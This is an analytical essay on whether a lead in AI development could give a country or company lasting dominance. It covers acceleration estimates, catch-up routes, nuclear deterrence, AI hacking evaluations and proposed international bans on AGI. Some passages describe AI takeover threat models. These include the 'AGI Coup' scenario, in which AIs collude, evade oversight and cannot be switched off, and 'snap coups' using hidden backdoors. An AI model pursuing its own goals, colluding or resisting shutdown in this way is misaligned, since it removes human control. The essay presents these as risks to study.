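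The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic, which let METR examine internal data and interview its staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is hard to evaluate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), where RSI means recursive self-improvement, METR concluded that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI is probably responsible for most of the acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Researchers at both organisations remain quite uncertain about what much of the redacted evidence means.

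Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that doubling the pace of AI progress takes about ten times the labour, though she is very uncertain. Capability depends on both training compute and better algorithms. If AI speeds up only the algorithms, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for capability to advance twice as fast. Finding better algorithms takes labour and compute for experiments. If these matter equally and the supply of compute grows no faster than before, labour has to increase by a factor of four to nine, the square of the speedup in algorithms. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises her estimate to about ten. Anthropic's staff informally estimate about twelve.

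The same assumptions show what p depends on. Suppose that doubling an AI's capability multiplies the supply of research labour by 2^a. With a fixed amount of compute that matters as much as labour does, research effort then rises by 2^(a/2). Suppose also that ideas have become harder to find, so that a developer with doubled capability needs 2^h times the effort to keep up the same percentage growth. Then:

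p = 1 + a/2 − h

If a = 2, for example, p is 1.5 when h = 0.5 but only 0.5 when h = 1.5. A lead compounds if AI adds research effort faster than ideas get harder to find. Anthropic has not seen strongly diminishing returns, which suggests that h may be modest, but the public evidence doesn't establish the value of a or h.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, examines each link in the loop. Compared with his earlier assumptions, he now thinks that better AI supplies much more research labour, that extra labour raises total effort more, and that extra effort improves AI slightly more. Doubling the pace without faster growth in compute is hard to reconcile with the strictest views of bottlenecks, under which extra labour achieves very little. But compute could still become the limit later, and some algorithms may work only at scales that nobody can yet afford. Davidson concludes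 that it is still uncertain whether progress will accelerate.

In a discussion of a post by Thomas Kwa, a commenter imagines researchers who spend half their time on work other than coding. If that other work is a strict bottleneck, even instantaneous coding can at most double their output. In the model, this would be a one-off rise in k. Anthropic's doubled pace could be a one-off rise of this kind or the start of continued acceleration, and a year of data isn't enough to tell which.

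A one-off speed-up would still help whoever got it first. If automation cut the doubling time from 7.2 months to 3.6, and the follower automated six months after the leader, the leader would gain a factor of about 1.8 over the follower in those six months. The ratio would stop growing once the follower had automated too. That lead would be commercially valuable, but it wouldn't put the leader permanently out of reach.

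### How far apart developers are now

The leading American laboratories are close together, at least in the models they sell. Qi (祁, 2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"), reports scores on a general ability index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon both score 62. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47 and ranks twelfth.

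Other measures make China look much closer. Bloomberg Intelligence, a research group cited in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), put the average gap at 10% to 15% over the previous year, 9% in May and 6% in June. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a figure of about 3%. China Daily is a state newspaper with an interest in reporting a small gap, but the choice of test matters more. Artificial Analysis revised its index at the end of October, adding real software engineering, scientific research tasks and more private questions. Under the previous version, the same Kimi model ranked fourth in the world.

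The newer tests seem the better guide here, because software engineering and research would drive the feedback loop. A gap in months is more useful than one in percentages, since nobody knows what three points on an index are worth. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible Chinese lag at up to nine months. With p = 1 and a doubling every 3.6 months, a nine-month lag would make the leader about 5.7 times as capable.

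The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so the gap between the best closed and open models is at least as large as the gap between the two countries. All these comparisons cover only released models. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, the forecaster Peter Wildeford points out that leading companies have stronger models in-house and run them with vastly more compute than outsiders can. Automated research uses these in-house models, so outsiders can't measure the lead that matters most.

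### What lets rivals catch up

Published ideas are the easiest way to catch up, because a follower who reads how the leader succeeded can skip the failed experiments. Those who expect leads to last reply that laboratories stop publishing whatever matters most. Anthropic's redactions support this view, since the company told METR that it wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Secrecy can't hide everything, though, because once a product is on sale, rivals know that it's possible and can focus their research accordingly.

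Employees also take ideas with them when they change jobs. A researcher can't legally take the model but will remember which approaches worked. This may matter less as AI agents do more of the research, because no single employee may understand what thousands of agents have found, and rivals can't recruit the agents. For now, people still direct the research at OpenAI, so their knowledge remains valuable to a competitor.

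A thief who stole the model's weights, the trained parameters that make it work, could match the leader's AI immediately, whatever the value of p. But the leader can guard the weights closely, and the thief would need enough chips to run the model at scale and enough skill to improve it. If the thief could run the model but not improve it, a leader that doubled its AI's capability every 3.6 months would be ten times ahead again after a year.

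Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, doesn't require breaking into a developer's systems. It helped Chinese developers narrow the gap, and Qi argues that American companies are now trying to stop it and so force followers to rely on their own models, compute, data and methods. The surest defence is to keep the best model in-house, because nobody can train on outputs they never see. But a developer that doesn't sell its best model gives up revenue that would help pay for the next one.

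Money can also help a smaller firm overtake the leader. Todd (2026) reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. Anthropic started with less revenue, so its faster growth is some evidence against the view that a lead reinforces itself because the best model earns the most and so buys the most compute.

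In the model, greater spending raises the follower's k. Suppose that p = 1 and that a follower with more compute doubles its capability every three months, while the leader takes 3.6 months. The follower makes up a six-month lead in two and a half years. If p = 1.2, the same advantage isn't quite enough, because the leader's curve becomes vertical less than two months before the follower's. A follower that doubled every 2.7 months would reach that point first. So even if p is above 1, a much richer rival could overtake the leader, provided the rival can obtain the chips and power.

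The leader also has to stay ahead of every competitor at once. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American companies at the frontier and dozens of strong Chinese developers. The more competitors there are, the more likely it is that one finds a shortcut. But dozens of firms may split chips and talent that would achieve more in one place.

### Takahashi's limit and the lucky exception

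A large lead in capability may give only a small advantage over rivals. Takahashi defines a decisive strategic advantage strictly, as having an effective countermeasure to every move an opponent could make. If rivals control similar amounts of matter and energy, gaining such an advantage depends largely on predicting what they will do. The leader has to predict further ahead than both the time its opponents take to react and the time signals take to travel.

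The computing power needed for prediction rises quickly as problems grow. Suppose that a problem with n variables takes 2^n steps to solve. A thousandfold increase in computing power then lets the leader handle only about ten more variables, because log₂ 1,000 is about 10. The leader's advantage grows with the logarithm of its computing power, so it would need exponentially more computing power than its rivals before it could count on repelling every attack.

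If A stands for computing power, a constant ratio of 3.2 therefore lets the leader handle fewer than two extra variables, and even the ratio of 1,100 that it reaches after two years at p = 1.2 allows only ten. Running many copies of the AI in different places doesn't remove the limit, because the copies have to share information and agree on what to do, and distributed computing theory shows that no network can guarantee both speed and agreement when connections fail.

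Takahashi's argument is weaker for easier problems. He mentions that some need only polynomial amounts of computation, and for these the benefit of more computing power isn't logarithmic. If the computation needed grows as n³, where n is the number of variables, eight times the computing power handles twice as many variables. Better algorithms can also find good approximate answers when exact ones would take too much computation. And a leader may not need an answer to every possible move, just as a strong chess player beats a weak one without examining every line. The mathematics doesn't show whether better prediction would defeat an armed rival.

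Takahashi allows one important exception to his assumption that leads fade. A developer might gain a large lead by luck and use it to secure a decisive advantage before the others catch up. He calls this a "frozen accident" because a chance event permanently fixes the outcome. The developer might secure that advantage by taking control of most of the world's computing resources, or by redesigning its own hardware so that its initial lead grows exponentially.

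People who believe a lead can last can argue that the exception is enough, because the first developer has to get lucky only once. They can also question the assumption that technology spreads at a constant rate, since secrecy and restrictions on distillation slow its spread and give a lucky leader more time. The time a leader needs depends partly on how long each new generation of AI takes to build. If a training run lasts three months, a developer with a six-month lead has time for two runs.

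## Would a lead in AI give its holder control of the world?

Two extra training runs might give the leader a far better AI than anyone else has, but other governments still wouldn't have to obey the leader, who would first need to turn the AI into weapons, wealth or influence. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a Center for a New American Security report on American and Chinese rivalry, points out that AGI would have to perform specific valuable tasks more cost-effectively than the alternatives. Sometimes it won't, and the lead will then bring little power.

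The leader also has to act before its rivals respond. Suppose it is L months ahead and needs C months to turn a new capability into a working weapon. Its rival needs R months to build a defence once it has an equally good AI. The leader then has the weapon, and the rival has no answer to it, for

L + R − C months.

If the leader is nine months ahead, needs one month to prepare a cyberattack, and its rival needs six months to build a defence, the rival is exposed for fourteen months (9 + 6 − 1). If the leader instead needs five years to build a missile shield and the rival needs two years to find a way round it, the rival is ready 27 months before the shield is. These numbers are invented, and the formula favours the leader because it assumes the rival needs an equally good AI to defend itself, which may not be true.

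### Routes to domination

Amadori and colleagues list technologies that supporters of the dominance doctrine expect from advanced AI. Some would mainly make war more destructive or confusing, such as bioweapons and "fog-of-war machines", which make battlefield information untrustworthy. Four others could more plausibly let one state defeat all the rest. The times in the table are rough guesses, because nobody has done any of these things.

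| Route | What the leader needs | How long it might take |
|---|---|---|
| Disabling cyberattack | Hidden access to a rival's military networks, including its nuclear command | Hours or days for an ordinary network, far longer for one with no outside connection |
| Missile defence | Sensors and interceptors that stop almost every warhead | Years of construction |
| Autonomous weapons | Huge numbers of drones, and armed forces that know how to use them | Months to design, then months or years to produce |
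| Explosive industrial growth | Robots that build more robots, plus energy and raw materials | Several doublings of the economy, so probably years |

A state that succeeded could force every other AI programme to stop, by threat or attack, and so make its position permanent. Some supporters of the doctrine hope for a gentler version, in which a coalition of democracies stays ahead and uses diplomatic pressure to stop AI from spreading. They aren't confident that the coalition would win, and they regard China as a serious contender.

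### The nuclear obstacle

The political scientist James Fearon argues that none of this is likely to work against a country with well-protected nuclear weapons. His chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) covers superintelligence as well as AGI. Before 1945, a state's ability to resist invasion depended on the size of its army and economy relative to the attacker's. Today North Korea, with 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, can deter an invasion because it could destroy cities without first defeating an army. Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction rather than a wrestling match, because the weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome and will accept a higher risk of nuclear war.

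This is a serious problem for the industrial route. An economy that doubled every year for five years would grow 32-fold. The American economy is already far more than 32 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States has been unable to make the regime give up its weapons.

To escape retaliation, the leader would have to destroy its rival's nuclear weapons before launch or stop nearly all of them afterwards. A first strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and buried stockpiles at about the same time, and the attacker could never rehearse it properly. If there were 200 targets and the attacker had a 99% chance of destroying each, the chance of destroying them all would be 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. Even with a 99.9% chance for each target, it would be only 82%.

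The calculation treats each target as independent, but a cyberattack might exploit a weakness that they all share, such as the command system. Fearon replies that an attack would probably disable the command system only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the system recovered. The defender could also isolate the system more strictly from outside networks and rely partly on random codes printed on paper.

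Rivals have even more ways to get around a missile shield. They can build missiles that change course unpredictably, add decoys, or deliver nuclear weapons by other means. Fearon suggests that a state could smuggle small nuclear devices into the leader's cities and hide them there. Russia's Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, already exists, and no missile shield would stop it. Russia seems to have developed it partly in response to American missile defence. Such countermeasures would make the world more dangerous, but they would also prevent the leader from controlling it.

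Fearon guesses that AI in autonomous weapons would help defenders more than attackers, because attackers must cross open ground and better targeting makes that deadlier. A brilliant drone design would also take time to deploy, since manufacturing, budgeting and military training involve thousands of decisions by people with conflicting interests. A supporter of the dominance doctrine can answer that a superintelligence would run the factories itself. That might shorten the delay considerably, but the leader's government would first have to hand over control of its arms industry.

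Fearon's case is strong against total conquest but weaker against lesser kinds of domination. Most countries have no nuclear weapons, and whoever leads in AI could coerce those that also lack a nuclear ally. Nuclear powers might not risk annihilation over territory that matters less to them. Fearon accepts that better targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan, and that a state that could cripple an enemy's communications while keeping its own secure would have a large conventional advantage, at least for a while. He has no answer to the possibility that AGI could reliably manipulate a country's leaders.

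### Four results of a lead

Pavel and colleagues give one actor the lead in four scenarios, which differ greatly in who benefits. In one, the New '90s, AI is better at finding security flaws than fixing them, so the American government takes direct control of its development. Foreign competitors are more than a year behind in building AGI and several years behind in using it. American AGI speeds up research in biology, materials and manufacturing, the economy booms, and the United States decides who else gets access to it.

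This is the closest of the four scenarios to what supporters of American dominance want, but it still falls short of world government. Even in the 1990s, when the United States was the only superpower, Russia and China governed themselves. The scenario also requires that the AGI be aligned, that the United States depend little on foreign suppliers, and that its government survive the social disruption with its legitimacy intact.

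In the Authoritarian Advantage scenario, China gains the most by using AI throughout its economy and society. It offers surveillance technology, infrastructure and shared computing power to governments in Latin America, Africa and the Middle East, while the United States is preoccupied with unemployment, disinformation and unrest at home. Pavel and colleagues suggest that AGI could also solve the "dictator's dilemma", in which subordinates tell a dictator what he wants to hear. Chatbots often flatter their users, so this would require an AI adviser that doesn't.

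In the AGI Coup scenario, a few companies rush their systems into chip design, software and military work without adequate safeguards. The AGIs coordinate, pursue their own goals and become so essential that nobody can switch them off. The United States and China both lose, and a coalition of AIs becomes the dominant power.

Mushroom Cloud Computing describes an American lead in AI that provokes a war before it gives the United States dominance. China sees the United States pulling ahead while American export controls deny it advanced chips. It fears falling behind permanently, so it threatens or attacks Taiwan, where most of the best chips are made. Pavel and colleagues compare this to Japan's reasoning before Pearl Harbor, but note that modern China has nuclear weapons and deep ties to the world economy, which might restrain it.

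Leaders would have to judge, probably quickly, how long a rival's lead would last. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which a Chinese company reached AGI before an American one. Participants wanted the US government to be able to tell quickly whether such a lead would last. Their own views on this affected how seriously they considered responses that could help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous.

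### Can the leader use what it has?

CNAS identifies five mechanisms by which AGI could change the balance between the United States and China. Each has limits:

- Faster economic growth increases a state's resources, but only once firms have adopted AGI and built the power stations, factories and laboratories to exploit it.
- Influence over the world's information could help a state win support abroad. Rivals can block foreign services, as China already does, so this would probably work best in third countries.
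- New military capabilities might win a conventional war, but they have to get past the nuclear obstacle.
- Large-scale misalignment or loss of control could do most damage to the state that deployed AGI first and most widely.
- The political effects of AGI, such as anger over lost jobs, could divide the leading country and distract its government.

The last two could leave the leader weaker than before. A country can also lead in one respect and lag in another. RAND researchers describe competition in AI as a pentathlon, with separate races to develop AGI, gain military power from AI, adopt it across the economy, dominate the global market and manage the risks. CNAS finds that AGI is rising among Beijing's priorities but isn't the main goal of AI development in China, as it is in Silicon Valley. China could therefore lose the race to AGI and still do well in adoption.

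This is a good argument against the claim that reaching AGI automatically brings dominance, but careful supporters of the doctrine don't make that claim. They expect AGI to lead to superintelligence, which would then carry out most of the steps needed to turn its abilities into power. CNAS mostly considers AI at about human level, where its argument is more convincing. It also sees some danger in coming second, since it advises the United States to prepare to reverse-engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first.

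In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry harder to cripple and develop ways to counter whatever AI-enabled forces its adversaries build. The strategy doesn't depend on who develops AGI first, and it doesn't aim to win the race to AGI or slow it. It is modelled on the Cold War, when each superpower made sure that enough of its nuclear forces could ride out an attack to retaliate. Frelinger and Mueller think an all-out race is itself a serious danger, driven by the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage.

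Rideout is meant to reduce R, the formula's term for the time it takes to answer a new weapon. That would be useful whether AI progress is fast or slow. It would work least well if the leader's advantage grew so quickly that each countermeasure was out of date before it was ready. Even then, some defences wouldn't have to keep up. For example, a submarine that survives an attack can retaliate however clever the attacker's AI is.

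Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, recommends something similar, combining resilience with promises by both countries not to attack each other's AI projects. He expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps" and at different times in different fields. If so, there will be no single moment when anyone could become dominant. He also expects many of its benefits to take years to arrive, because people have to validate discoveries and manufacture products. But incremental steps can still happen quickly, as they recently have in hacking.

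### Hacking tests and weak cryptography

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the British AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. By 1 December two OpenAI models had beaten the institute's hardest simulation, a better-protected network called Zero Energy that was built without a deliberate way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

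Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes important limits of the test. The institute had switched off the model's safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Still, GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. At that price, attacking a thousand similar networks would cost about $50,000, which any government could afford.

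Avoiding detection and breaking into well-defended targets might be obstacles to AI cyberattacks. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation by Irregular, found that the model could reliably find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets but didn't succeed against fully hardened ones. It scored 100% on tasks that simulate network attacks but only 52% on evading detection, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reserves its "Critical" rating for models that can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. In August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra, which it had not yet released, had reached that level.

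A disabling attack on a major power would require much more than this. The attacker would have to enter thousands of networks unnoticed, including isolated ones, and strike them all at once while professionals tried to stop it. The tests make such an attack look more achievable than it did in the spring, but they don't come close to showing that it is possible. Defenders have also been warned. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency told organisations to reassess their resilience.

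The news about cryptography is better evidence on whether a lead can stay exclusive. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. Both companies told the American government and are keeping their methods secret. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics.

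AI can clearly produce knowledge of strategic value, since intelligence agencies would prize a way to read protected messages that no other country had. But two companies made discoveries of this kind within months of each other, and neither could have kept the advantage to itself for long. They have not said whether they found the same flaws or exactly when, so the gap could be days or most of a year. Their discoveries show that a lead is hard for a company to keep. Since both companies are American, this is not evidence that China has made the same discoveries or soon will.

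Defenders could respond without rediscovering the flaws themselves. According to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, the National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to quantum-resistant encryption. Paoletto (2026), in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, reports that eight technology companies backed a faster switch. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own deadlines forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. This was an unusually easy case because the replacement standards already existed. Even so, new encryption can't protect messages that have already been intercepted and stored, so a country that broke the old system first could keep learning secrets from its archive.

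The discoveries also bear on Fearon's suggestion that nuclear command systems combine strong encryption with printed tables of random codes. AI may weaken the encryption, but no computer can break a code by calculation if it is truly random, at least as long as the message and never reused, though spies could still steal the tables.

### Who would be in charge?

Arguments about dominance often treat "the United States" or "China" as the first mover without specifying who in that country would give the orders. Carvalho (2025) argues in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that keeping AI under human control is only part of the problem, because the people who control it must also be controlled.

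Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, describes how a company that reaches AGI first might gain political power without an army. In this scenario, governments eager for growth and worried about foreign rivals exempt AI companies from ordinary rules. The companies absorb much of the economy, including energy and logistics, and other firms come to depend on them for mental work. They can then punish a country by cutting off its access, which would have much the same effect as a general strike. Carvalho presents this as an unlikely extreme, and it depends on competitors being unable to catch up cheaply, since customers would otherwise switch to them.

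A government can also take control of a company on its territory. Carvalho recalls that Ford's factories switched from making cars to making bombers during the Second World War. In the cryptography case, the companies consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. Soghoian (2026) says in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, citing Reuters, that the NSA has since made the AI laboratories stop their cryptography research and has proposed rules for future work. He thinks the restriction is unwise and won't work. But it suggests that an American company doesn't fully control its own lead, at least in matters of national security.

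A small group might use AI to seize power from within. Coups normally need the cooperation of soldiers, police and officials, many of whom may refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, whom Fearon cites, warn that the head of an AI project, a head of state or a military officer could replace these people with AI systems loyal to one person. The systems might control robots and drones, and their loyalty could be hard to detect. Amadori and colleagues describe "snap coups", in which whoever controls a superintelligence overturns the existing authorities. To prepare, an engineer might hide a backdoor in the AI, or an outsider might insert one through a cyberattack.

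Nuclear weapons deter foreign armies, but a government can't use them against plotters in its own capital. Seizing the state that leads in AI could therefore be much easier than conquering the world, and it would give the plotters that state's weapons and its lead in AI. They would still face other nuclear powers, so they might have absolute control of one country but not of the world.

The AI itself could also end up in charge. The AGI Coup drops the dominance doctrine's assumption of human control and makes four assumptions of its own, which Pavel and colleagues state openly:

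1. Capable AIs can come to pursue goals that conflict with human interests.
2. Human oversight and technical safeguards fail to stop them, partly because people tend to defer to automated systems.
3. Many AIs collude effectively, on a larger scale than any experiment has shown.
4. Together they can overthrow governments.

The fourth is the hardest to assess, because it depends on defences that nobody has built yet. Even without the third, people could still give AIs power for the sake of efficiency.

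The consequences of winning depend on who or what the first mover is. A government that remains answerable to voters and courts might share the benefits, and its citizens could replace it if it didn't. A small group with machines that reliably obeyed it could rule indefinitely, and if it ruled the whole world, it would have the drawbacks of Bostrom's bad singleton. An AI with its own goals might have no reason to keep people alive.

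Suppose an American official values a victory under lawful control at +10, one that ends in a coup at −50, and one that ends in loss of control at −100. If she gives these outcomes probabilities of 70%, 15% and 15%, the expected value of winning is 7 − 7.5 − 15 = −15.5, even though the most likely result is good. She might still prefer an American victory to a Chinese one if she thought a Chinese project would be as likely to lose control, and that the result would be worse if it kept control. Someone in Kenya might rank the outcomes differently, since Kenyans can't vote out an American president, a Chinese leader or the head of an AI company.

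## What would a ban on AGI require?

The official who put a negative value on winning could instead try to stop everyone, including her own country, from building AGI. People use "ban" for three different policies. A permanent prohibition would rule out AGI forever. A moratorium would last until developers could show that it was safe to continue. The Off Switch, which Barnett and Scher favour, would only prepare the laws and inspections that governments would need if they later decided to stop.

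Even strong supporters of a ban tend not to want a permanent one. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, wants to close the "gates" to AGI and superintelligence but accepts that humanity may eventually choose to open them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, draft a fifteen-article treaty with no expiry date, which they intend to last only until the danger has passed. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the draft as one example of such an agreement, so other versions could set different limits.

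An Off Switch requires less of governments. They could help build one even if they doubted they would ever need it, and they could use it in a smaller emergency, such as an AI system escaping from its developer. Barnett and Scher imagine several settings that would stop different activities for different lengths of time. A full halt might begin with an emergency response, continue as a pause of months or years, and become a moratorium lasting decades or even centuries. The main difficulty is timing, because a false alarm would be expensive, but the switch might no longer work if capable models had already spread widely.

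### Where the line goes

Aguirre would prohibit AI that combines autonomy, generality and intelligence, all at or above the level of the most capable people. AI with only one or two of these properties counts as a tool, and the rules get stricter as it approaches the threshold. AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players, is highly capable but narrow, so it would be legal.

This describes what people fear, but an inspector would struggle to measure it. A model might pass inspection and then gain autonomy from software added later. Aguirre therefore adds hard caps on the computing power that developers may use to train and run AI. He would also make developers strictly liable for harm from any system that combined the three properties, so victims wouldn't have to prove negligence.

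Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that ability or reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Their draft therefore limits the computation used in a training run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer.

| Training run | Rule |
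|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approved methods only, with written permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited, apart from special exemptions for uses such as medicine |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

These limits are strict. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows what scale is dangerous and because algorithms improve every year, getting more out of the same computation. The draft also treats any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer's stated purpose.

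The draft targets superintelligence, but it is meant to stop progress earlier, before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research. It may already be too late for that. The draft mostly controls training because, in August 2025, it wasn't clear that running existing models could bring superintelligence much closer. Scher and colleagues warned that once a model could do a large part of AI research, a ban would also have to control its use, which would be more invasive. Given how much AI already seems to speed up research at Anthropic, a ban adopted now would probably have to monitor what existing models were working on, and the draft offers little guidance on how to do that.

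### Countries, chips and models

A ban would have to cover every country. In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but let others continue, the next competitor might take a couple of years to catch up. Under their draft agreement, the two countries would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could later admit others. Countries that joined could keep buying and using AI chips under supervision, while those that refused would lose access to them. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could follow the rules without signing, as it already does with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

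Governments would have 120 days to find every cluster of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s, a widely used NVIDIA chip, and bring it into a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would be affected. Owners would keep their chips but have to accept inspectors. The threshold is based on the training limits. Sixteen H100s running well perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would reach 10²² FLOP in a week but need two years to reach 10²⁴.

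Intelligence agencies can easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips, and probably one with 10,000. Scher and colleagues are unsure about 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100. To find clusters of 20 or 30 chips, governments would have to rely on sales records, informants and the police.

People could keep using existing models. No government can recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded, so the draft prohibits only large amounts of further training. Delay is therefore a problem for supporters of a ban, because the ban would freeze AI at roughly the level of the best models released before it began.

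### The ban on research

Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and they would rather not do it. But they see no alternative, because a new method that needed little hardware could make the limits on chips useless, perhaps without warning.

Their draft restricts research on making general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, on spreading training across unmonitored sites, and on designing or manufacturing better AI chips. Nobody could fund, publish or teach research that was prohibited outright. Researchers could still develop AI for particular purposes, such as drug discovery or climate modelling.

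There may be few enough people to monitor. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Inspectors could interview them, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Governments could also pay them to do other work, as the International Science and Technology Center has done with former Soviet weapons scientists since 1994. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions more know the basics.

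This kind of monitoring also depends on people doing the research. A secret project staffed mostly by AI agents would need fewer human experts, leaving fewer people for inspectors to question and fewer potential whistle-blowers.

### Punishment and exit

If one country suspected another of cheating, it could demand an explanation within five days. The Executive Council could then order extra monitoring, make the offender give up hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could sabotage, seize or bomb the facilities. The attacker would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and why, and stop once the threat had ended. It could not take territory or overthrow the offender's government, and the other members would promise not to retaliate.

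This might work against a small state, but an attack on the United States or China would face the nuclear obstacle that Fearon describes. The Council couldn't do much about them either, because it acts by consensus. Either country could block a ruling against itself, or even an inspection of a suspicious site on its own territory. Each would have to rely on its own spies and threats. Whether these would be enough depends on how well each could verify the other's compliance and how much each expected to gain from cheating.

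A country that wanted to leave the agreement would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. The other members could still attack it if it then tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this goes further than the withdrawal terms they found in past treaties. They have some reason to want stronger terms, since North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

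They suggest several conditions for lifting the ban. Alignment researchers would need a record of solving problems over many years, and experts would have to agree that the researchers' methods would work on a superintelligence. Lifting the ban would also require strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored project to continue development. Governments might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power.

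None of these conditions has a precise test, and the limits stay in place unless every member of the Council agrees to relax them. A temporary ban could therefore become permanent without anyone choosing that. Aguirre thinks humanity as a whole should decide whether to go further, but under the draft two governments could end up deciding.

### Does a ban need a disaster first?

In RAND's Corked Bottle scenario, governments agree to a ban only after an accident, such as a large-scale AI malfunction that damages critical infrastructure. The resulting treaty restricts the development of AGI and opens data centres to international monitors. The United States and China both sign it but secretly continue developing AGI. They worry that AGI would be unreliable, but they also want its advantages and suspect each other of cheating. Because the monitoring is patchy, each watches for indirect evidence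 of violations, such as a run of scientific breakthroughs or unusually fast economic growth in the other country.

The treaty still slows both countries down and keeps AGI away from terrorists and other groups, as long as AGI remains expensive to build. But Pavel and colleagues call the situation highly unstable, because either power could openly break the treaty.

To prompt a ban, an accident would have to frighten governments without destroying them, and it would have to happen before AGI became cheap. Even then, people might draw different conclusions from it. Barnett and Scher note that the same evidence of AI risk convinces some people and not others. If an AI system caused a national blackout, one government might seek a treaty, another might only repair its grid, and a third might take over its leading AI company and try to build AGI faster.

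Barnett and Scher don't think a disaster is strictly necessary for a ban, and two precedents partly support them. States agreed to ban blinding laser weapons in 1995, before the weapons were widely used in war. In 1975 biologists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed to avoid certain experiments with recombinant DNA because of dangers that were still hypothetical. But nobody gave up much in either case. Disasters don't reliably produce bans either. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, 23 years after Hiroshima, and let five countries keep their nuclear weapons.

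A disaster would probably make a ban more likely, but a treaty written in a panic could easily have weak monitoring, as in the Corked Bottle. This is a good reason to build an Off Switch early, so that governments already have working inspections if they suddenly want them.

### What the precedents show

Past bans mostly covered technologies that were less profitable than AI, easier to distinguish from harmless activities, or of doubtful use in war.

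| Banned or restricted technology | Commercial value | Ease of detection | Military value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Low, since power stations remain legal | Fairly easy, because they need rare materials and large plants | Very high |
| Biological weapons | Low | Hard, because vaccine laboratories use similar equipment | Doubtful, because disease is hard to control |
| Chemical weapons | Low | Moderate, because many ingredients have industrial uses | Limited against a well-equipped army |
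| Cloned babies | Low | Hard before birth | None |
| AGI | Potentially enormous | Easy for huge data centres, hard for small ones and for research | Potentially very high |

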